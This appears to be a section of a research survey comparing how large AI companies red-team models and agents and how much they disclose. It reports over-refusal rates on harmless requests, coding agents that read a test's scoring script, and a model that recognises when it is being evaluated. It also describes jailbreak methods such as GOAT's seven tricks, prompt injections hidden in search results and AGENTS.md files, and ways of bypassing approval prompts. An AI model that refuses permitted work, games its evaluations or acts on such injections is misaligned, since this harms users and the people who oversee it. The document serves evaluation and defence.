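The fourth step addresses a weakness of PyRIT, which scores what an agent writes without checking what it does. Microsoft designed the evaluators to report only whether something happened, so an engineer can use the same one in two tests. Sending an email counts as a failure in the poisoned-document test but as a success in a second test, where the user asks for one. Without the second test, an agent that had stopped sending email altogether would look secure.

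An example in Microsoft's documentation runs a test ten times and passes the agent if at least 80% of the runs are safe. The table shows how often agents of different quality would pass, and how much a successful attack would cost at $0.10 an attempt.

| How often the agent obeys the hidden instruction | Chance of passing the test | Attacker's cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | $2.00 |
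| 10% | 93% | $1.00 |
| 20% | 68% | $0.50 |
| 30% | 38% | $0.33 |
| 50% | 5% | $0.20 |

An agent that falls for the attack 30% of the time would pass the test more than a third of the time. The test can run on every code change, though, and such an agent has only about a 6% chance of passing three times in a row. The 80% threshold can therefore detect sudden deterioration, but it is far too lax for an agent that can move money. A stricter threshold would take more runs. To be confident that an agent obeys the attack less than 0.5% of the time, engineers would need about 600 safe runs in a row for each attack they want to cover.

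In Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, Siva Kumar said Microsoft's incident-response team had already used RAMPART on a real vulnerability. The team generated 100 variants of the reported attack, applied its repairs and ran the variants again. He said the tool reduced weeks of expert work to hours. He didn't say how many variants still worked afterward, which would be the better measure of whether the repairs succeeded.

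With RAMPART, engineers write and run the tests themselves and treat a failure like any other bug, so the red team no longer has to come back to check a repair.

Clarity, which Microsoft released at the same time, addresses mistakes made before any code is written. Microsoft says the most expensive safety failures almost always come from design decisions that nobody questioned early enough, such as giving an agent a tool it didn't need. If a red team finds such a mistake in a nearly finished product, the developers may have to redesign it. Clarity asks a team what problem it is solving and what could go wrong, has several AI models examine the plan from different angles, and saves the answers as text files beside the code. If the team later changes its description of the problem, Clarity prompts it to review the decisions that depended on the old one. Microsoft has not published a comparison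 of projects with and without Clarity.

### Repairs that cause new faults or come undone

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn, without giving an example, that a repair can introduce new risks. The Phi-3 models provide one. Microsoft tested them on XSTest, a public set of 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that it should answer. The older Phi-2 refused 1.5% of the harmful prompts and 0.4% of the harmless ones. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts, but also 26.4% of the harmless ones.

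Microsoft describes this as a well-known trade-off, but it is steeper for some models than for others. Phi-3-medium refused 79% of the harmful prompts and 12.4% of the harmless ones, while a Llama 3 model from Meta refused 81.5% of the harmful prompts and only 2.4% of the harmless ones. A product that refuses one harmless question in four will annoy customers, and an impatient developer may weaken its safeguards to get the old behaviour back.

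Improvements in a model's general abilities can also make it easier to attack. Shi and colleagues have tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that resistance to prompt injection didn't improve along with the model's other abilities. Versions that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. Microsoft's testers had suspected the same of the larger Phi-3 models.

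Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend purple teaming as a partial answer. Attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) work together continuously instead of taking turns, so the attackers can find out whether a new filter blocks legitimate requests or opens another route while the defenders are still working on it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may raise the cost of attacks more than a single round of red teaming would, but they offer no measurements. OpenAI's loop is similar in practice, although a model does much of the attacking.

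Further training can also weaken a model's safety training after release. A customer who downloads a Phi-3 model and trains it further, perhaps on its own support tickets, changes the same parameters that make the model refuse harmful requests. The refusals may weaken even if the tickets contain nothing harmful. Someone can also train the model specifically to remove its refusals, and after doing this once, may get it to answer almost every request. The 75% drop in harmful content therefore applies to the models as Microsoft released them. A company that adapts a model needs to repeat the safety tests on its own version, and controls outside the model are safer to rely on because further training doesn't change them.

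### Will prompt injection go the way of the buffer overflow?

Bullwinkel and colleagues end their eighth lesson by saying they expect today's prompt injections to become like the buffer overflows of the early 2000s, which layered defences and more secure design have largely brought under control but not eliminated.

A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data to a section of memory than the section can hold. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses it carefully can make the computer run it as instructions. Prompt injection is similar because the attacker also supplies data that the machine treats as a command.

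The remedies are harder to transfer to language models. Programming languages can check the length of data automatically, and a processor can refuse to run anything in memory marked as data. Both are strict rules that work without recognising an attack. A language model has no such rule for separating instructions from data, only tendencies it learned in training. Shi and colleagues report that academics generally agree that training alone can't fully remove this kind of weakness, and their results for Gemini 2.5 fit that view.

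OpenAI compares prompt injection with scams and social engineering, and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The headline of Nolan (2025), *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes experts who call the risks "a feature not a bug". On this view, an assistant is useful because it acts on what it reads, which also makes it possible to deceive. Banks don't expect to abolish fraud, but they limit transfers and ask for confirmation so that a single deception does less damage.

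Microsoft's comparison is more convincing for the software around the model than for the model itself. A developer can't guarantee that a model will always treat an email as data rather than instructions, but can stop the assistant from sending anything to an address the user hasn't approved. Shi and colleagues point to CaMeL, a 2025 design that treats the model as an untrusted component and tries to defeat prompt injection through the structure of the system. Such designs are closer to the defenses against buffer overflows, which used strict rules to protect programs even when nobody had yet found their individual bugs.

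## Published practice at Meta, Amazon, Salesforce and other large deployers

Before the full release of its Muse Spark model in 2026, Meta attacked both the model and Meta AI, the assistant built on it. The assistant was easier to jailbreak than the model. The software around a model can limit the damage when the model fails, but it can also make the model fail more often. A company will notice this only if it attacks both the model and the finished product, but many published accounts of red teaming cover only a model.

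### Meta's Llama models

Meta's early work was on models that other people could download. *Llama 2* (2023) describes exercises by employees, contract workers and outside vendors, who wrote some prompts in other languages but looked for harmful output only in English. Meta used their findings as training data and attacked each new version over several months. It also tracked how many previously successful prompts failed against the next candidate. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Meta's measure of vulnerability fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Microsoft later reported the same 75% drop for Phi-3, although the two companies measured different things.

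*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers more areas, including other languages, long documents, tools and images. It separately discusses "system-level safety", meaning classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs. Each developer who built on Llama 3 chose whether to add these classifiers, so Meta's tests of the model couldn't establish that any particular product was safe.

### How GOAT holds a conversation

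Meta's researchers also automated a more persistent attacker. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) describes the Generative Offensive Agent Tester, in which one language model tries to talk another into breaking its rules. Pavlova and colleagues argue that most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot copy tricks from the internet and ask in a different way when it refuses. Most of these people, they say, don't have access to the chatbot's parameters or spend hours perfecting one prompt.

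The attacking model has had no safety training. Its instructions describe seven tricks in plain language, which fall into three groups:

- **Controlling the wording of the answer.** The attacker dictates the opening words or forbids the usual phrases of refusal.
- **Distracting with safe requests.** It mixes the harmful request with unrelated tasks, asks for a safe and an unsafe answer together, or asks for a safe answer and then its opposite.
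- **Using fiction.** It sets up a hypothetical situation or gives the target a character to play.

At each turn, the attacking model writes an observation about the last answer, a thought about its progress, a strategy and a reply. The target sees only the reply. In one example, the goal was to get GPT-3.5 to write a poem glorifying the Nazi party. Its first poem included some doubts. The attacker noted them, moved the story to a world in which the Nazis had won the war, and got a poem without doubts. A tester could add an eighth trick just by describing it in the instructions.

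Pavlova and colleagues gave GOAT 100 harmful goals from a public benchmark, with ten conversations per goal and at most five turns in each. At least one conversation succeeded for 97% of the goals against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. Because the conversations were so short, the result is good evidence that safety training at the time protected poorly against ordinary persistence.

The 97% figure counts a goal as reached if any of its ten conversations succeeded. If the goals were equally difficult, a success rate of only about 30% per conversation would produce that result. The judge also assessed up to 50 answers per goal. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it would count about 40% of the failed goals as successes.

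GOAT also beat Crescendo, the jailbreak that escalates gradually, on every model in the test. The researchers gave both methods the same attacking model and the same limit of five requests, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But Crescendo needed more turns to reach its best results, so the limit probably favoured GOAT. The researchers set it because one of the targets, a Llama 2 model, could hold only a short conversation.

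### Meta AI against the model inside it

GOAT tests models, but Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, also covers a finished product. The company's preparedness, red-teaming and alignment staff wrote it with its AI security team. They tested versions of the model at regular intervals during training and again before release. After a preliminary assessment, Meta released an early version to a small percentage of users before the full launch. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk made the main decisions on whether the risks were acceptable. Microsoft and Google have said less about who makes these decisions.

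To test resistance to jailbreaks, the team collected 202 harmful requests in ten areas and put each through up to five stages, stopping at the first success:

1. Ask for the harmful content directly.
2. Try 23 published attack templates, such as encoding the request.
3. Try 30 attacks of the kind an amateur might write. Half use known tricks, and a model writes the rest for that request.
4. Try 16 longer and more elaborate attacks, some of them a page long.
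5. Have a language model hold conversations of up to five turns, learning from each failure.

The team ran the same stages against Muse Spark alone and against Meta AI, which adds Meta's instructions, tools and defences against misuse. The team built a direct connection to Meta AI because sending thousands of attacks through a chat window would have been impractical. This connection had no misuse monitoring, so a real attacker might succeed less often.

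When the team first ran the tests, Meta AI failed on 63% of the requests, compared with 44.6% for the model alone. Meta traced most of the gap to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that tell the assistant how to behave. These instructions made the model more willing to carry out specific product requests, and so less likely to refuse harmful ones. In the model's written reasoning, the testers found cases where it tried to follow both the product requirements and the safety rules in the prompt, which could conflict with its safety training. Rewriting the prompt lowered Meta AI's failure rate to 52%.

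The table compares the two after that repair. The figures are for Meta AI's Thinking mode, the slower of its two modes. Lower is better in every row.

| Test | Muse Spark alone | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded by the fifth stage | 44.6% | 52.0% |
| Average risk score on FORTRESS, a test run by the company Scale AI | 20.3 | 24.0 |
| Malicious cybersecurity requests that at least one template got through | 9.0% | 8.2% |
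| Harmful requests that led the assistant to run a search | 18.3% | 1.1% |
| Malicious cybersecurity tasks for an agent that it helped with | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Harmless questions refused on the public test OR-Bench | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions refused | 11.0% | 17.6% |
| Harmless cybersecurity tasks for an agent refused | 4.3% | 27.2% |

The remaining gap in the first row is about 15 requests out of 202, which could be chance. The original gap was about 37 requests, too many to explain by chance. FORTRESS, which an outside company ran, points in the same direction.

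Meta's defences nearly eliminated harmful searches, but Meta AI also refused more than a quarter of harmless cybersecurity tasks. Meta says the fall from 9.0% to 8.2% confirms that its defences provide additional protection, but the difference is about five requests out of 600, well within the margin of error.

Meta also checked whether Meta AI follows its content rules across languages and types of media. Meta says the assistant met internal standards, which the company set partly by looking at competitors, but gives no figures for these checks.

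### People attacking Meta AI by hand

Meta hired an outside company, HandshakeAI, to attack early versions by hand. Its testers could use language models to help them write but couldn't run automated attacks. They spent about 149 hours in all, concentrating on sexual crimes, violent crimes, non-violent crimes and self-harm. Nine of their 58 attempts against Meta AI's Thinking mode succeeded. Each attempt was a series of reworded prompts and took 1.62 hours on average. That is about one success per ten hours of work, so at $50 an hour a jailbreak would cost about $520 in labour.

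Meta then improved the system, and the testers returned to 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions. They rewrote their prompts and adapted as they went, but only two attempts succeeded. Because the testers could try to work around the changes, this is better evidence of a repair than replaying the old prompts would have been. With such a small sample, though, the true success rate could still be as high as about 20%.

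These results can't be compared directly with the 52%. The automated tests had about 70 single messages to try on each request before the conversations began, while HandshakeAI's testers chose their own goals and decided when to give up.

### Prompt injection through search results

Meta AI could search the web when it launched with Muse Spark, so a stranger could get text to the model by publishing a page. Meta tested this with simulated users who asked factual questions while the search results contained hidden instructions. The instructions were meant to make the model insert a phishing link, extract the user's personal details, give a false answer or waste computing time. Some came from handwritten templates, and others from an attacker, adapted from GOAT, that could revise its text after seeing the result.

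In the simpler version, an injection worked 22.2% of the time on one attempt and 64.1% within five. In a harder version, with instructions in several places, those rates rose to 77.3% and 90.0%. For Claude Opus 4.6, made by Anthropic, the rates on the harder version were only 4.0% and 6.7%.

These results are for the model, not the Meta AI product. Meta considers the one-attempt figure more representative of the product, because outsiders couldn't connect their own programs to Meta AI at launch, which would make it hard to refine an attack. But an attacker with an ordinary account could publish a page, ask Meta AI a question that leads to it, read the answer and edit the page. They could do this five times by hand in an afternoon, unless Meta's monitoring detected it.

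Meta adds that Meta AI is good at keeping disallowed content from search results out of its answers. That would help if an injection made the model give instructions for a crime. It is less clear that it would stop a false answer or a link to a convincing phishing site, since neither has to break a content rule.

### Muse Spark 1.1 and a stricter judge

In July 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and let outside developers build on it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives a jailbreak success rate of 0.5%, down from 25.2% for the first Muse Spark. The April figure for that earlier model was 44.6%. It fell to 25.2% with no change to the model, because the testers had improved the language model that judges the answers so that it raised fewer false alarms.

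The team had already tried to solve this problem in April. They reviewed an older judge's verdicts by hand and found that up to 30% of the highest-scoring answers were false alarms, such as answers that never addressed the question. They added a second check of those answers, but the results still fell by more than two-fifths after the next revision. The same judge scored both models in the July comparison, so the improvement to 0.5% is probably real. The April comparison between Meta AI and its model also used a single judge, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the gap would remain under the new judge.

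Adversarial training also seems to have helped against prompt injection. Gray Swan, a security company, attacked both models with its private collection of injections. With one attempt per target, its success rate fell from 6.1% to 0.3%, and with 100 attempts it fell from 66.6% to 23.8%.

Coding agents did worse. In one test, Meta gave the model real programming tasks and hid instructions in documentation that an agent would normally read, including the AGENTS.md files that NVIDIA's testers had also exploited. The attack succeeded if the agent sent out a secret key planted in the workspace. It worked 24.2% of the time on one attempt and 68.2% within five. It never worked on a set of simpler, invented tasks, so testing on those alone would have missed the vulnerability.

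The testers left out any defences around the agent to find out what the model could resist by itself. Meta advises developers to add such defences, including a strict list of permitted tools, an isolated workspace and limits on outgoing connections.

In another test, without an attacker, Meta placed coding agents in workspaces that contained a hidden danger, or gave them reckless instructions, and checked whether they warned the user. In the first runs, the agents suspected a test about 30% of the time. A bug had left part of a command from the testing software in their prompts, and some agents found it suspicious, read the script behind it and tried to work out how the test would score them. After the bug was fixed, Muse Spark 1.1 voiced suspicion of a test in only 6 of 321 runs.

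A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested the first Muse Spark and found that the model recognised tests more often than any other the group had seen. Meta found only limited evidence that this changed the model's behaviour.

Meta has said its safety reports will show ["where our evaluations fell short"]. The bug and the revised judge are useful examples because both could have produced believable but wrong results.

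### Salesforce's fuzzai

Salesforce's *Automating the Adversary*, which appears to date from late 2024, describes tests of the first version of the company's Copilot. That product later became Agentforce, a set of AI agents that work with companies' customer records. The Offensive Security team and the Office of Ethical and Humane Use attacked it with direct prompt injection to see whether it would produce offensive, irrelevant or incorrect answers despite its guardrails. As at Microsoft, security specialists and people concerned with harm tested the same product.

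The testers wanted to reword their attacks automatically without changing the meaning. One of them specialised in fuzzers, programs that feed a piece of software large amounts of altered input to find out what breaks it, and saw that the same idea would work here. The result was fuzzai, an internal library. Salesforce says its design has many parallels with Microsoft's PyRIT, which came out about two months after the work began. A typical run has five steps:

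1. The tester supplies some starting prompts, written for the product under test.
2. "Mutators" reword each prompt, for example by paraphrasing it or adding bias.
3. A validator discards failed rewordings. The rewording model may refuse the job, or may answer the prompt instead of rewriting it.
4. The product receives the prompts that remain.
5. A judge, which can be a model or a set of rules, labels the answers.

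The third step matters because failed rewordings would make the product look safe when nobody had attacked it. As Salesforce describes it, fuzzai, unlike GOAT, doesn't use the product's answers to choose its next attack. Salesforce was working on an agent that would read the documentation for a feature, such as one that summarises customer calls, and plan attacks to suit it.

Salesforce says the tests led to nearly 60 findings in eight of its technologies. The targets included Einstein Copilot, two Agentforce products and the company's xGen models. Product teams sorted all the findings by urgency. Salesforce doesn't say how serious the findings were, how many prompts it took to find them or how many the teams fixed.

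The testers also used fuzzai to help train a detector for prompt injections. Recall, the share of real injections it caught, improved by 27%, and false alarms fell to a third of their previous rate. Salesforce doesn't say whether the 27% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If the old detector caught 60% of injections, the new one would catch 76% in the first case and 87% in the second. Because the testers used fuzzai for both the training examples and the test, the detector may be better at catching fuzzai's rewordings than an outside attacker's.

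In a test of image filters, Fuzzai sent unsafe pictures to models and counted the refusals, which also spared testers from looking at the pictures.

Salesforce's *Ben Risher*, a profile of one of its testers, describes his team's job as finding technical, reputational and legal risks in models, products and features, much like NVIDIA's three kinds of risk. The company also recognised early that chat tests weren't enough for agents, giving the example of a privacy failure that appears only when an agent calls a function to fetch data from a Salesforce database. Its team was therefore looking into sandboxes filled with synthetic data, where agents could act without touching customers' records. These measures would not have stopped the Drift thieves, who used valid tokens.

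### Amazon's tests of what its models can do

Some of the testing Amazon has published on its Nova models is easily mistaken for red teaming. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* assesses whether the model is capable enough to be dangerous. For that 2026 assessment, Amazon gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, transcripts of the model attempting AI research tasks and scores from standard benchmarks. METR concluded that the model did not reach Amazon's threshold for automating AI research.

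METR based its conclusion about the Nova model's abilities mainly on results that Amazon supplied. Further information from Amazon helped METR rule out a severe underestimate of those abilities. The conclusion doesn't show whether someone could trick a product built on Nova into leaking data.

Some capability tests bear indirectly on safety. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) reports results from a public benchmark that checks, among other things, whether a model notices that none of its tools suits a request. Nova Pro got this right 65.1% of the time and the smaller Nova Lite 49.1%, compared with 82.9% for GPT-4o. An agent that gets it wrong may use an unsuitable tool even without an attacker. But this kind of benchmark couldn't have uncovered the Amazon Q vulnerability, which was in the system that built the software.

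### Comparing the six companies

The table summarises the main published tests from these companies. Amazon's row covers only tests of ability, so readers can't use it to judge the company's red teaming.

| Company | What the tests cover | Method | Figures disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Models and finished products | Manual attacks and PyRIT, for security and harm together | More than 80 operations on more than 100 products; few success rates |
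| Google | Products and the company's defences; Gemini in a simulated assistant | Simulated intruders; automated prompt injection | Detailed success rates for Gemini |
| NVIDIA | AI applications and agents | Handwritten chains of exploits; garak | Detailed accounts of individual flaws; few counts |
| Meta | Muse Spark models and Meta AI | Automated attacks in stages, attackers based on GOAT, outside testers | Success rates for many tests; none for Meta AI's content checks |
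| Salesforce | Models, Copilot and Agentforce products | Manual assessments and fuzzai | Nearly 60 findings in eight technologies; no success rates |
| Amazon | Abilities of Nova models | Benchmarks; METR's review of Amazon's results | Benchmark scores and a conclusion about one threshold |

The companies that publish the most figures tend to test a model, or a simplified assistant built for the purpose. A model is easier than a product to attack thousands of times under the same conditions, because a product changes from week to week. Meta warns that its figures for Meta AI describe the assistant only around the time of launch. Microsoft, NVIDIA and Salesforce publish more about finished products, but mostly counts or descriptions of single failures.

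Meta's figures for its finished assistant mostly concern harmful content and misuse. They don't cover the weaknesses NVIDIA's testers keep finding, such as document stores with the wrong permissions or images that leak data. A company could therefore do very well on every test in Meta's report and still have these weaknesses.

Developers who build on Muse Spark 1.1 have the least information to rely on. Meta tested hostile system prompts written to break the model's rules, and these attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time. But Meta's own staff wrote the prompt that weakened Meta AI in April, and they meant it to make the assistant more useful. A customer who writes a prompt for a shopping or banking assistant could cause the same problem without knowing it.

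## What the companies publish and what they withhold

Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA have published a great deal about how they attack their own products, including threat models that others can copy and tools that others can run. But a bank planning to buy an AI assistant for its customers to use can't find out how many serious faults the testers found in it, or how many were repaired.

The companies are most open about method. They publish their vocabulary, their tools, selected case studies and a lot of advice. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) includes a "commitment to sharing information about how we govern AI", which is a promise about process.

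Some of this material needs no further evidence. NVIDIA's reasoning is enough to support its advice that developers not run a model's output as code, and it hardly matters how many applications had the fault. But Bullwinkel and colleagues' remark that simple attacks "often" work as well as gradient-based ones is a claim about frequency, so it needs figures to support it.

### Products without names

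Bullwinkel and colleagues identify the systems in their five case studies only by type, such as a chatbot or a text-to-image generator. A reader can't tell whether the image generator is still on sale, or even whether Microsoft built it.

Microsoft names some of the products it has tested. The Phi models are the best example, since the company also published their failures. Microsoft offers case studies of Fara-7B, a small model that operates a computer, and Browse with Copilot, a feature that carries out tasks on the web. For Browse with Copilot, staff listed the prompt-injection and privacy risks, red-teamed the feature with realistic attacks, added layers of protection and released it as a preview. The case study's summary describes how Microsoft managed the risks but doesn't include how often the attacks worked.

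Google's red team is more guarded. "We can't speak to specific exercises," Fabian told Help Net Security in 2023, before describing a fictional one. Google's report from that summer also illustrates each of its six attack types with an invented example. The examples explain the techniques well, but the attacks in them always work, so they don't show how often Google's defences stop real ones.

NVIDIA names other companies' products, such as PandasAI, Cursor and Codex, but keeps its own applications anonymous. This is reasonable, because people who use PandasAI need to know that their version has a vulnerability, whereas an internal NVIDIA tool may have no users outside the company.

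### Counting operations but not faults

Microsoft publishes the most numbers about its red team's work, and nearly all of them measure activity. It reports more than 80 operations on more than 100 products from 2021 to October 2024. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the company reported 67 operations for 2024 alone.

Together, the two figures give reason to doubt one of the paper's charts, which shows the percentage of operations each year that tested for harm and for security flaws. If the team worked at a steady pace in 2024 and counted operations the same way in both documents, it had done about 50 by October. That leaves roughly 30 for 2021, 2022 and 2023 combined, an average of ten a year, so one operation would change a year's percentage by about ten points. The shift towards testing for harm may well be real, but the chart's early percentages are probably based on a handful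 of projects each.

NVIDIA's count is vaguer. Harang mentioned "dozens" of systems in August 2024, and NVIDIA mentioned "dozens" of applications in October 2025, so the number could have doubled in between or barely changed.

These figures do not include a count of faults. The five case studies, drawn from more than 80 operations, were chosen to illustrate the paper's lessons and could be either typical or the most striking. The paper also does not report how many operations found nothing serious, which would help readers judge the products and perhaps the testers.

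### "Very high frequency"

Microsoft's June 2026 post on agents gives exact figures for other people's software but not for its own red team's results. It reports that OpenClaw had more than 336,000 stars on GitHub, that an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it, and that its marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins. For the red team's results, it uses "very high frequency" for the bypassing of human approval, "high frequency" for indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning, and "several engagements" for attacks that needed no human action along the way.

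"Very high frequency" might mean that the bypass worked in nine of ten operations, or in 40 of 100 attempts against the one agent with the worst approval screen. A company that relies on approval prompts would respond differently to those two results.

The post is still useful because it describes how the bypasses worked. Testers wore people down with repeated requests. They exploited agents in which the model decides when to ask for approval and sometimes doesn't ask. They also split a dangerous action into steps that each looked too small to need a check. An engineer can look for these weaknesses in a product without knowing how common they were in Microsoft's tests.

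### Repairs, delays and arguments

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a repair in only one of the five case studies, the video application with the outdated FFmpeg. For the others they record only a weakness, such as insufficient safety training, so readers cannot tell whether it was fixed. This is partly because Microsoft's product teams do the fixing.

Examples of delayed launches are even harder to find. Microsoft and Google both say they hold back products that aren't safe, but neither has named one. According to NVIDIA's AI-generated summary of its post on defining red teaming, human red teaming is "a critical part of model-release decisions" and the findings go into the documentation for its models. The summary carries a warning that it may be incomplete.

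The companies' publications don't mention arguments between red teams and product teams. The best evidence on them comes from *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 people recruited in China, including staff and contractors at technology companies, university researchers and people on government projects. The researchers coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the resulting 266 labels to find problems that the participants shared.

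Eleven participants said that red teaming began only after the developers had built the software, when a serious finding means expensive rework. One contractor recalled that by the fifth day of a test his boss was hinting that the defenders ought to win. Another had found a way into the back end of a weather-prediction system and paused the sensors connected to its AI. According to him, the leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said. An engineer at an online retailer said her company would "aim to be the second least" compliant on AI safety.

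The study is better evidence of what a published account can hide than of how Microsoft or Google operate. Its sample is small, and more than half of the participants had done the work for less than a year. The engineer who made the "second least" remark described Microsoft as a company that could afford to take security seriously, though she was judging from outside. But if testers stop when a manager asks them to, their report will list fewer faults, and readers won't know why.

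| Information | Microsoft | Google | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of tested products | Some, including Phi and Browse with Copilot; none in the five case studies | Invented examples for red-team exercises; Gemini in separate research | Outside products; its own applications unnamed |
| Amount of testing | More than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024 | No count | "Dozens" of applications |
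| Number and severity of findings | No count | No count | The three most significant kinds, without counts |
| Failure rates | Mostly words; figures for Phi and for a test assistant | Detailed for Gemini in a simulated assistant; none for exercises | None for its own applications |
| Repairs | One in the five case studies; the Phi training cycle | Described in general terms | General advice; a dated history for PandasAI |
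| Launches delayed | A policy, without an example | A policy, without an example | No example |

### What model developers disclose

The makers of large models often publish a system card or safety report with a new model, describing how they tested it. Some of these reports give failure rates. Meta's report on Muse Spark, for instance, includes the embarrassing result that harmful requests got through the company's assistant more often than through the model alone.

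Model developers vary a lot in how much they publish. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) covers six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on a model called Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. Examples of the harmful behaviour were public for only three. Anthropic went furthest in one of its exercises, releasing a dataset of 38,961 attacks so that others could test their own models. In its other exercise, on national security risks, it kept the specifics private.

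Companies usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers, who spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, but not what they spent on experts, although two of the exercises lasted six or seven months. Feffer and colleagues point out that publishing costs carries little risk and would help outsiders work out whether they could afford to run such a test themselves.

A rate in a system card can also mislead, for the same reasons as any attack success rate, but critics can examine it. Readers could see that Meta's figure for Muse Spark had changed because its judge had changed, whereas a phrase like "very high frequency" could stay the same under a new judge without anyone noticing the switch.

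### Reasons for secrecy, before and after a repair

A company shouldn't publish a fault that attackers can still use. Security researchers customarily report a fault privately, give the owner time to fix it, and then publish. NVIDIA roughly followed this practice with its PandasAI findings.

This reason for withholding details mostly disappears once a fault is fixed. Microsoft itself updates cloud services such as the video application, so no customer is still running the old version. With downloaded software, some users will take months to update. A fix may also be incomplete, as NVIDIA showed when it got past the one for PandasAI. Publication can even prompt a fix. Feffer and colleagues describe researchers who got ChatGPT to reveal its training data, told OpenAI, and published 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work only after they had published.

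The risk of helping attackers is a better reason for withholding prompts. A jailbreak that no longer works on one chatbot may work on another, and nobody can patch prompt injection the way they patch FFmpeg. But this reason applies to the text of attacks, not to summary figures. Suppose Microsoft announced that its testers reported 90 serious faults last year, that product teams repaired 81 before release, and that the median repair took three weeks. An attacker would learn nothing useful except that nine faults were open at release, and he probably assumed something similar already.

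Legal risk is one reason to withhold findings, though companies have little incentive to discuss it. A written record that a company knew of a fault and released the product anyway would interest a regulator or a customer's lawyer. Fixing the fault later doesn't remove that risk if people used the product in the meantime. The risk should be much smaller for faults fixed before launch, since no customer encountered them. Red teams exist to find faults in time for such fixes, so a company could publish many of these cases without much legal danger.

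Reputation is another reason to withhold results. A company that reports 90 serious faults looks worse than one that reports none, even if the second has hardly tested anything. Repairing the faults doesn't change this, because the headline would still be about the 90. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research that found strong incentives against disclosure for this reason. Of the four reasons, this one protects users least. It also best explains why the companies say so little about old, repaired faults, though that is an inference from what they publish.

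The reputation problem would be hard for any company to solve alone, but a shared standard would help because every company would then publish a number. Bullwinkel and colleagues ask how red teams should standardise their work to communicate their findings clearly. Feffer and colleagues propose that reports include at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the company did about the findings, and which other tests the system went through.

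### Companies that sell protection

Microsoft and Google both sell security software, and customers who worry about agents are good for that business. Microsoft's June post on agents appears under a menu of its security products and a link to start a free trial, but the menu runs across the whole site, so it is no evidence that the red team wrote the post to sell anything. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that building trustworthy AI "is good for business". The acknowledgements in the paper on 100 products thank the company's "thought leadership team", a marketing phrase.

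A company in Microsoft's position has a motive to play up threats in general and to play down faults in its own products. Together, these motives could explain why Microsoft gives exact figures for OpenClaw but describes its own operations vaguely. Microsoft could also have copied public figures where they existed and followed a confidentiality rule where they didn't.

The companies' advice is less suspect than their choice of which facts to publish. Much of the advice costs nothing to follow, since PyRIT and garak are free and developers can stop using `exec` without buying anything from NVIDIA. Some of the companies' statements also run against their interests. NVIDIA admits that its testers still find the well-known image trick for stealing data, and Microsoft, which sells AI, writes that the work of securing it will never be complete.

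### Red teaming as reassurance

Feffer and colleagues use the phrase "security theater" in their paper's title, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They think red teaming is valuable and accept that companies may do it well in private, but they object to presenting it as the answer to every worry about AI when its public definition is so loose. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times without specifying who should do it or what should happen to the findings. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments, even firms with experience of red teaming wanted more concrete guidance.

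Feffer and colleagues found their six cases by searching public reports and news stories. All six turned up risky behaviour, and none ended with a decision not to release the model. But a company that quietly abandons a model is unlikely to publish a report about testing it, so the search would tend to miss cases in which a red team had stopped a release. They argue more convincingly that an internal team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release, while an outside team may recommend it but have no power to enforce it.

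They also sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk they tested. Sixty-nine tested only for risks people disagree about, such as what counts as hate speech. Nineteen tested only for harms nearly everybody would call unacceptable, such as leaking private data, while 14 covered both kinds and two covered neither. Product red teams look better by this measure. For example, NVIDIA's three most significant findings all concern stolen data or a stranger's code running on somebody's machine.

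In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue, without new data, that testers concentrate too much on finished models, although red teaming began as a way to question plans before anyone acted on them. They propose starting before any code is written, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continuing until the system is retired. Their criticism fits much academic work but fits Microsoft and NVIDIA less well. They nevertheless cite Microsoft's own paper to support it.

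Their point about follow-up is harder to answer. They want organisations to track each finding, rank it, repair it and check that the repair hasn't caused a new fault. Without that, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA may do all of this internally, but almost none of it is public. Majumdar also works for an AI company, Vijil, so both sides have commercial interests.

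### The companies' best reply

The companies could answer that they write for engineers, and the people who have to fix a particular fault already get the details. An engineer who reads about the five-layer attack on PandasAI can check her own application right away, and a count of NVIDIA's findings wouldn't help her do that.

The companies could add that red-teaming numbers are easy to misuse, since they depend on which prompts the testers chose and how long they spent testing. Publishing is also mostly voluntary, and a company that suffers for being candid will publish less the next year.

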